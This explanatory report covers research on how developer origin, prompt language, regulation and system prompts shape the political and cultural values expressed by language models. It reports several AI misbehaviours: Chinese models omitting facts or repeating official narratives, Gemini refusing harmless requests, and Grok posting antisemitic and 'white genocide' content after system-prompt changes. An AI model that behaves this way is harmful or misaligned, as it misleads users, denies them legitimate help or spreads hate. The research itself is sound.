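# How Political, Cultural and Linguistic Context Shapes the Values and Behaviour of General AI Models

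## How a general AI model comes to have values, and where context enters

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen all run on such models. Their developers train them further to handle questions and tasks on almost any subject, so people call them general. Their answers to contested questions, such as whom to blame for a war, how to weigh a career against a family's wishes, or whether a politician did more good than harm, depend partly on who built the model, which language the user writes in and what instructions the service's operator has given it. Researchers in computer science, political science and linguistics study these differences mostly by asking many models the same questions in several languages and comparing the answers.

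### What it means for a model to have values

Researchers often say that such models differ in their "values", a term that implies nothing about inner experience. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, and identifies values from the responses alone. In one of its examples, a student asks for career advice. Any useful answer gives some weight to salary, fulfilment and family expectations, even if it mentions none of them. A model that consistently steers such students towards secure jobs, across many conversations, values security in this sense. Studying a model's values therefore means recording regularities in what it recommends, praises, refuses and leaves out.

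A model's description of itself seems to be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too much, and put each item to every model 30 times. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' answers to everyday requests. The self-descriptions were stable, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters judged it much more guarded than average. These traits concern style and caution, so the result extends to political values only by analogy, but it is still a good reason to define values by behaviour.

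A model's behaviour includes what it leaves unsaid, which can take several forms. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models with 145 questions about Chinese politics. Some replies were refusals, which declined to address the question. The Chinese model ChatGLM, for example, apologised that, as an AI assistant, it could provide only objective information. Others were omissions, which address the question but leave out a fact central to it. An official-narrative answer goes further and repeats a government's position as fact. A reply can combine omission with official narrative. A Chinese model's answer to a question about internet censorship in China did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and stated that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

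When a model refuses to answer, the user knows that something is missing. Omissions and answers that repeat an official narrative give no such sign, and a study that counts only refusals will miss them. If a developer trains a model to refuse less, the refusal rate falls whether the new answers are informative or only repeat the official narrative. Refusals also show a slant only when compared with the model's responses to similar cases. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives models pairs of legal scenarios that differ only in which country attacks and which is the target. It counts a refusal as unequal treatment when the model refuses for one country and not for the other. A model that refuses both is unhelpful but treats the two countries equally.

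### The path of one question

Suppose a user asks how the Chinese government controls the internet. Context has been shaping the answer since long before the user typed anything.

The first training stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the text. The accounts of a subject such as internet control that are common in the text therefore become the likely continuations, without anyone telling the model what to conclude. Accounts differ by language, so the mix of languages in the collection matters. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some subjects, including collective protest, largely absent from Chinese digital text, and that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data.

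Researchers disagree about how far pretraining text explains a model's politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the English training collections of three models whose data are public. Politically engaged documents made up about 5.4% of the pretraining samples, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents correlated with the stances of the models at 0.88 on average, and the correlation was already strong in most base models, which have been through pretraining only. Ceron and colleagues claim only an association, and the result doesn't settle the question. Each correlation rests on eight points, and the stances in the pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably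 match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer shows the model example answers, has people or other models rate competing answers, or writes down principles and trains the model towards answers that fit them. For the question about internet control, the model's answer can depend heavily on how the raters' instructions define a balanced reply. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) isolated this stage by comparing seven base models with the finished chat versions from the same developers. Each model read short accounts of clashes between two countries and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15 for favouring China before post-training and +2.91 after it, which is odds of about 18 to 1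 in China's favour.

In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the score toward the developer's own country or region. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight. The general pattern is therefore suggestive, though the Qwen result is strong. All the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

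Bladon and Bent's result probably doesn't contradict Ceron and colleagues' by much, because Ceron and colleagues measured views on matters such as welfare and migration, while Bladon and Bent measured preferences between countries. A forced choice may also miss associations that a base model has. The base version of Mistral, a French model, put almost no probability on either permitted answer. Post-training also uses text, and Ceron and colleagues found that this text had fewer political documents than pretraining data but was more heavily skewed, with more than six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the set of example answers. A model plausibly learns a range of positions in pretraining, and post-training then makes it far more likely to express some of them.

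The law a developer is subject to affects a model's behaviour only through the people who choose the training text, instruct the raters and install filters around the finished product. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require such services to uphold "core socialist values". A company worried about a sensitive question about the internet could delete documents from the training data, train the model to use approved wording, or intercept the question before it reaches the model. The user might see much the same reply in each case.

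Context also enters through the system prompt, the instructions a service's operator gives the model before the user writes. The system prompt is part of the deployment context, which is everything the model is told or can infer about where it is being used, by whom and for what. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested how models interpret historical events that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China describe differently. The models favoured particular countries' versions, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect. Similarly, when Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37 but did not disappear.

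The last entry point is the user's language. Bladon and Bent varied the language of the account and the language of the question separately. With both in English, Mistral scored -3.02 on favouring China. Its score rose to -1.09 with an English account and a Chinese question, and to -0.03 with a Chinese account and an English question. They conclude that the language of the account explains nearly all of the effect, which seems too strong given that changing the question alone moved the score by almost two units. Mistral's English figures are also somewhat unreliable, because the model put only about 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Qwen, the most pro-Chinese model in the sample, moved the other way, from +3.09 with everything in English to +1.86 with everything in Chinese, so a Chinese prompt does not always produce a more pro-Chinese answer.

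### Why the kinds of context are hard to separate

Political context means the laws, government positions and conflicts that surround a developer or a user. Cultural context is the norms, manners and references that a community shares, and linguistic context is the language of the training text and of the prompt. In Chinese text, the three are mixed together. For example, a post on the social platform Weibo is written in Chinese, may use irony or allude to a classical story, and comes from someone who knows what the platform deletes. Its indirection could come from literary habit or caution, and often comes from both. A model trained on millions of such posts absorbs the influence of language, culture and media system together. English text is not neutral either, since American and British institutions have shaped it.

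Pan and Xu used two comparisons to try to separate the possible reasons why Chinese models refuse more questions. First, they asked models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Refusal rates were higher in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese developers was much larger than the gap between languages. Second, they looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. If general cultural differences or weaker technology explained the refusals, the gap between developers should have persisted on these questions, but it shrank sharply. This is fairly good evidence against a purely cultural or technical explanation. It is less useful for separating legal compliance from censored training text, because both affect the same sensitive topics. Pan and Xu note that their design is observational and does not establish a causal link to regulation.

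### The two-by-two comparison

Most studies in this field compare developer origin (the country where the organisation behind a model is based and regulated) with prompt language. The numbers below, invented to show the arithmetic, give favourability towards the Chinese government on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invented example | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
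| Chinese model | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| American model | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Origin gap | 30 | 25 | |

The Chinese model scores 30 points higher than the American one in Chinese and 25 points higher in English, so the average origin effect is (30 + 25) / 2 = 27.5. Switching from English to Chinese adds 15 points for the Chinese model and 10 for the American one, so the average language effect is (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5. The Chinese model's answers depend somewhat more on the language, by 15 - 10 = 5 points. Statisticians call this difference an interaction.

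None of these figures identifies a cause. The 27.5-point difference combines the effects of everything that differs between the two developers, including training text, raters, legal duties, default instructions and model ability. The 12.5-point difference could come from different associations in Chinese text, a translation that shifted the tone, or a filter that reacts to Chinese keywords. A company that obeyed a strict law could produce the same four scores as one that only trained on censored text. The table also doesn't show which score is fair. A score of 50 is only the middle of the scale, and *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) argues that neutrality is itself culturally defined.

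The number of models a study compares also matters. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares one Chinese model with one American model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, across languages, so it cannot separate the effect of origin from other differences between the two companies' products. Buyl and colleagues used 19 models and found effects of both region and language, but also clear differences between Alibaba's and Baidu's models when both answered in Chinese.

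How much a model's answers vary with its country of origin can depend on the questions asked. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys of moral and social values. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting in Chinese changed this only slightly. Pan and Xu, however, found that answers about censored political topics differed widely by the model's origin. These findings are compatible, since a developer can have strong reasons to control answers about dissidents and none to adjust answers about family or work.

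### Models that grade models

Researchers have to turn the models' answers into numbers. Refusals are easy to detect. Pan and Xu searched short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable", and this method agreed with human and model evaluations more than 90% of the time. A keyword list cannot detect a loaded description or an answer that follows an official narrative, and reading every reply by hand takes a long time when a study collects thousands of them. Researchers therefore often use a model grader, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. For example, Buyl and colleagues had each model describe a political figure, then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person.

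A model used as a grader may share the bias it is supposed to measure. If it treats a slanted phrasing as neutral when it writes, it may also treat it as neutral when it grades, so the slant doesn't show up in the results. Something similar happens even when models grade factual answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that graders mark wrong answers as correct when they make the same mistake themselves, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own developer or model family. Excluding the grader's own model from the test is not enough to prevent this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 9 graders with 39 models and found that every grader gave higher marks to models more similar to itself.

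*PoliticsBench* (2026) assumes that every grader has a political lean, so it averages the scores of three graders from different points on the spectrum. The three agreed closely, but they strongly penalised right-leaning test answers and did not place a balanced answer at the centre. Agreement among graders is therefore weak protection against a lean they all share. Contreras found a related warning sign on a trait close to helpfulness, where models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with scores from model graders but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. He treats the difference as suggestive because it rests on 25 models and a single test.

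Model graders can also be inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade parallel material in 25 languages and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was about 0.3, so a 12.5-point gap between languages could partly reflect inconsistent grading. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never checked their grader against human judgments. *Jury Duty* (2026) found that graders don't always lean towards American views. Its six graders gave ratings closer to Chinese than to American human ratings, and showing them examples of human ratings strengthened that lean.

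Abboud and colleagues took more precautions than most. Their main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, came from a company whose models they did not test, and it judged every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. They rescored everything with a grader from another family, GLM-4.7, and hid the country names from both graders for part of the material. The ranking of the models held up and the masking changed little, so the graders' own views of particular countries probably did not drive the result. Two people also scored 50 of the 5,600 pairs without seeing the graders' verdicts, and they agreed reasonably well with the main grader. That is a small sample, though, and all of these checks would have missed a slant in wording that both graders and both readers took for neutral.

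## What governments and developers require of models

Laws, technical standards and company rulebooks state what a model is supposed to do, whether or not its answers comply. China's written requirements are unusually detailed and even specify how many test questions a company should prepare. The American federal order on political bias in models covers only what the government buys, so developers write most of the rules about models' values in the United States.

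### China's law on generated content

China's basic regulation on generative AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve terms that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also prohibits content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as obscenity and false information. Some of its other requirements would be familiar in most countries, such as preventing discrimination and making generated content more accurate.

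The political terms in Article 4 are broad. A true account of a famine or a violent crackdown could violate the ban on content that harms the nation's image, and the article contains no guidance on how a provider should reconcile that ban with its duty to be accurate.

Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover a public chatbot. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

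The Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt research that never reaches the public. This affects how to interpret many experiments. A researcher abroad who runs an open-weight Chinese model on a university computer isn't using the company's regulated service, so the company's filters are absent. If the model still avoids a subject, the cause is its training.

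### How technical standards turn the law into tests

A company can't easily test a model against a phrase like "national unity", so China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, wrote more specific requirements. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024; TC260-003), providers were to carry out specified checks before filing and submit the results. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025), is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is only recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that wants to file a service has a strong reason to follow it.

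Both documents list the same 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others concern business violations, the rights of other people, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. The provider writes three sets of test questions, called banks, and checks the model's answers to a random sample from each.

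| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With samples of 300 questions, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. Providers should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

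The numbers are the same in both documents, but their legal weight has changed. TC260 placed the refusal rates in its main text. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% pass rate there but moves the bank sizes and refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods. Its main text now gives only a general rule on refusals, which is that the model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer everything else.

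The limit on refusals probably matters as much as the demand for them. The bank of questions a model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by training its model to refuse all questions about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without producing anything on the list of risks, and the easiest ways to achieve this are to train it on official wording or to have it leave out awkward facts. The standard requires neither, but it gives companies a reason to use both in place of refusals. The 2024 document went a little further in this direction by requiring providers to check what users typed in every conversation and guide the model towards "positive" content.

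Developers have to build much of this into the model itself. The 90% test applies to the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards doesn't count. The standard also requires developers to treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality during training. The people who label training data must learn the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and a second person must approve all safety-related labelling. If companies follow the standard, the resulting behaviour should largely remain when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

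The rules on training text apply even earlier, before a provider collects data from a source. The provider must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks. It then filters what remains. TC260 also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard's section on data sources no longer contains that ban, although filtering would presumably remove much of the same text.

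The 2025 standard added a requirement that question banks cover every language the service supports. The 2024 document required several sources of training text for each language but had no such rule for test questions. A company following the 2024 document could therefore have tested its model entirely in Chinese, which may have contributed to the lower refusal rates in English that Pan and Xu found. The new rule sets no minimum number of questions for each language, so a bank with 1,900 Chinese questions and 100 English ones would seem to satisfy it.

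It isn't clear how strictly anyone enforces these details. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, questions in its introductory note whether the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft the standard, so its tests are probably ones that large developers thought they could pass.

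### Filing and enforcement

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes running totals of filed generative AI services. Its notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a separate local registration. These applications must display the model's name and number.

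Filing has sped up. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. Another 497 joined in the first ten months of 2026. These totals count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out. They also don't show how any particular model answered the test questions.

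The regulator also runs enforcement campaigns called "Clear and Bright". According to China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse* (2025), a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI began on 30 April 2025. Its first phase covered illegal applications and the labelling of generated content, and its second covered rumours, false information and pornography. By late June the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, the state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Its examples were face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled content.

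A second campaign, begun in April 2026, dealt more directly with the training and filtering of general models. Its targets included providers that had failed to file and platforms whose filters were too weak. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports action against more than 14,000 products in the first phase and the removal of nine open-source datasets. Regulators in Zhejiang province examined training text, checked how well models screened content, and organised repeated testing. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu built a model to review conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns.

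These are the government's own figures, published through state media, and they don't separate political content from fraud or pornography. They are good evidence that providers face consequences for failing to file or filter, but much weaker evidence of how often regulators have punished a company because its chatbot gave the wrong answer about history or politics.

### The 2026 rules on human-like services

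In July 2026, China extended its rules to services that simulate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes bans on encouraging self-harm, fostering emotional dependence that damages real relationships, and manipulating users into irrational decisions. The political prohibitions also apply to these services, and *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) lists content that endangers national security, honour or interests before self-harm and excessive flattery of users, as the first of the prohibited activities.

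China's rules on human-like AI require services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users to submit a security assessment to the provincial regulator (张 and 蔡, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). The rules also forbid virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. A draft would have gone further on culture by requiring training data in line with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture", according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* by Rahmat Lim & Partners.

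These rules do not cover ordinary question answering, customer service or work assistants unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The same model can therefore face different legal duties in two products. A company might allow it to agree warmly with a user's plans in a work assistant but train or instruct it to be more restrained in a companion app. A study that tests the model only outside these products would miss this difference.

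### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

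In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts. It also told them to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report biased output. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order's effect depends largely on the terms agencies write into contracts and whether they enforce them.

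The order and the Chinese Measures both use market access to influence what models express. The Chinese rules cover every public service and list prohibited content. The American order applies only to sales to the federal government, and vendors can meet much of its requirement through disclosure. It may still affect other users, because a company that trains one model for all its customers might change it for everyone to keep a federal contract.

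The order also leaves unclear what counts as neutral, because it demands neutrality while calling one side's position in a current American dispute dogma. A developer could make its model more balanced or move its answers towards the administration's views, and describe either change as compliance.

### Gemini and Grok

Developers also steer their models without any government order, and two companies have publicly acknowledged cases that went wrong. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users shared its pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some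 harmless requests. Google's attempt to correct one bias contributed to a government rule against another, as the American order of 2025 cites altered images of historical figures as one of its reasons.

The second case concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social platform X. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, in breach of company policy. It then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and blamed an update, separate from the language model itself, that had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

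In both cases the developer confirmed the cause, which outside tests can rarely establish. Google attributed its error to how it had tuned the system, whereas a few lines of instructions changed Grok's public behaviour almost at once, without retraining. Test results for a product like Grok can therefore go out of date within a day, even when the underlying model stays the same.

### Company rules for different countries

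Companies that sell one model around the world have to decide how far a country may change it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, allows a local version to use local languages and accents, respect local law and reflect local norms and values. In Estonia, for example, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the national curriculum.

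Some of the policy's limits apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI builds with governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable mass surveillance, terrorism or other severe harms, or allow anyone to use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting users' privacy. Further promises cover only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may change language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user in the answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it has added.

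That notice would turn a silent omission into something closer to a refusal. The protection is weaker for products that someone else offers. The general limits might rule out a propaganda campaign, but they don't clearly prevent a government's own chatbot from describing that government favourably.

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published the same day, illustrates this gap. It describes a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI was developing with the Emirati company G42. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the UAE government would use it. Unnamed people familiar with the project said it would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

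The details were still undecided in February, and a government's hope is weaker evidence than an instruction OpenAI has agreed to carry out. The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where local law restricts an answer. Albergotti also reports that OpenAI makes such local versions through additional post-training, because retraining the whole model would cost too much. A local version would therefore keep most of what the global model learned in pretraining, including associations the local government might dislike.

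In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, describing the character and conduct it trains them towards. The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even if some people will not welcome it. On cultural difference, Claude should help people on their own terms and be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

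Anthropic's constitution lets operators adjust many of Claude's defaults within limits that Anthropic sets, but it doesn't list what a country may change. Claude should still tell users when it can't help with something, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. For its consumer products, OpenAI also promises to tell users the reason.

Both companies rely on a distinction between facts, which should stay the same everywhere, and matters of value or custom, which can vary. Countries disagree about which questions are factual. For example, one government treats its sovereignty over a territory as a fact, while its neighbour treats the territory as disputed. An instruction to be balanced doesn't determine which description a model should use.

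### From written rules to behaviour

Documents can show who had a duty, what a company intended and when either changed. Researchers can use this information to predict how models will behave. For instance, if China's 2025 standard affects models as its text suggests, Chinese models built after November 2025 should refuse fewer ordinary questions about China's political system and behave more similarly in Chinese and English. If those changes don't appear, companies may be ignoring the standard, or the older models may already have met it.

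A model's behaviour can differ a great deal from the written rules. Chinese providers write their own test questions, so two companies can both report a 95% refusal rate and still have models that respond differently to the same question about a protest. Google didn't intend the images that Gemini produced, and xAI said the change to Grok's prompt broke the company's own rules. Even when an answer matches a rule, the rule may not have caused it. OpenAI's promise to announce omissions is easier to check than most, because anyone can ask ChatGPT the same questions in two countries and compare the answers.

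## Value surveys given to models

Researchers give models questionnaires written for people and compare the answers with those of national samples. The comparison shows whose views a finished model's answers resemble on subjects such as divorce, religion or obedience to parents. Researchers can't learn this from government rules or company documents.

### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of people's beliefs whose seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022. In one part, people rate 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Researchers give a model the same question and tell it to reply only with a number. They repeat this many times because the answers can vary. How much they vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. At 0 the model almost always gives its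 most likely answer, and higher settings allow more variety.

The researcher then averages the answers to each question and measures how far these averages are from a country's. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) measures the distance between two sets of answers by squaring the difference on each question, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The example below uses this formula with invented figures for two questions.

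| Invented example | Divorce | Death penalty | Distance from American average | Distance from Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American average | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Chinese average | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Model asked in English | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Model asked in Chinese | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In English, the model's answers differ from the Chinese average by 5 points on each question. Both squared differences are 25, so the distance, which is the square root of their average, is 5. In Chinese, the answer on divorce moves to within 1 point of the Chinese average, while the answer on the death penalty moves away to 7 points. The squares, 1 and 49, also average 25, so the distance is still 5. In both languages, the model is closer to the Americans.

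According to *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that models underrepresented non-Western views on questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five versions of GPT with 112 countries on ten questions, and all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

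### Ten Chinese and ten American models

Those early results came mainly from American models, so the lean could have reflected where the developers were based. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (December 2025) tested this with ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and ERNIE, and ten American models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

The models answered the 19 World Values Survey questions about justifiable actions and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire's 36 statements cover six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. Every model took both surveys 20 times in each of six conditions, combining two languages with three personas (a Chinese person, an American or no stated nationality). The human answers came from about 500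 people per country for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and more than 2,300 per country for the World Values Survey.

Some people and some models give high ratings to everything. To correct for this, the researchers rescaled each respondent's answers to an average of 0 and then compared the patterns of answers using cosine similarity. After this rescaling, cosine similarity is the same as ordinary correlation, so 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation. The drawback is that two respondents with the same pattern count as a perfect match even if one is far more permissive than the other.

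The models were more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, by about 0.30 on the World Values Survey and about 0.18 on the moral questionnaire. These gaps appeared even though the researchers compared Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans with the models' answers in English. On the World Values Survey, the gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, there was no detectable difference between the two groups of models.

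Matching the prompt language to the participant's country raised similarity slightly on the World Values Survey, by 0.042, and matching the persona raised it by 0.038. Both effects were less than half as large on the moral questionnaire.

The researchers then removed parts of each survey to see which ones produced the gap. Removing the care statements narrowed the gap on the moral questionnaire by about a third, because Americans and models rated these statements highly while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. The models weren't more American on everything, since the loyalty and authority statements brought them closer to the Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey, the questions on homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to contributed most to the gap, but none accounted for more than about a tenth of it.

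The paper suggests several causes, including the large share of English text on the web, Chinese developers' possible use of American models' output as training data, and post-training's emphasis on harmlessness, which closely resembles the questionnaire's idea of care. The experiment can't distinguish between them. The World Values Survey result without personas comes from only 15 of the 20 models, because the other five refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. All 20 models predate China's national standard of November 2025.

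### Do models answer differently in Chinese?

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025) seems to contradict this result. Lu, Song and Zhang gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE tests from cultural psychology in Chinese and English. In Chinese, both models gave more interdependent answers, which put the group's goals before the individual's, and more holistic answers, which pay more attention to context. In English, their answers were more independent and analytic.

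Four tasks measured social orientation. In three, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", and in the fourth they chose between pictures of overlapping circles, where more overlap meant a closer relationship. Three more tasks measured cognitive style. The models judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or circumstances, solved logic puzzles, and estimated how likely a situation was to change.

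MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that the researchers also asked GPT to help an insurance company choose between two slogans. One was "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." The other began "Your family's future, your promise." GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. This is better evidence of a practical effect than the ratings, because a company could plausibly ask for this kind of advice.

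Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, too few to support a general claim, and used only 4 to 12 questions per task. They say the tests ran at temperature 0. Repeated runs at that setting produce nearly identical answers, so they can't make up for a small set of questions. Sun and Wang add that Lu and colleagues didn't release their prompts, and that the models may have seen the published scales in training. They also consider it misleading to describe statistical patterns in text as a social orientation or a cognitive style. This objection is weaker if the terms refer only to regularities in the answers.

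For their re-test, Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new questions for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models in both languages. They found no overall effect of language. In the first experiment, changing the language moved the average answer by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding a sentence saying that people often grow and change moved it by 0.165. But some individual models did respond to language, including GPT in two experiments and ERNIE in one. ERNIE also responded to language in a repeat of the overlapping-circles task, as it had in the original study.

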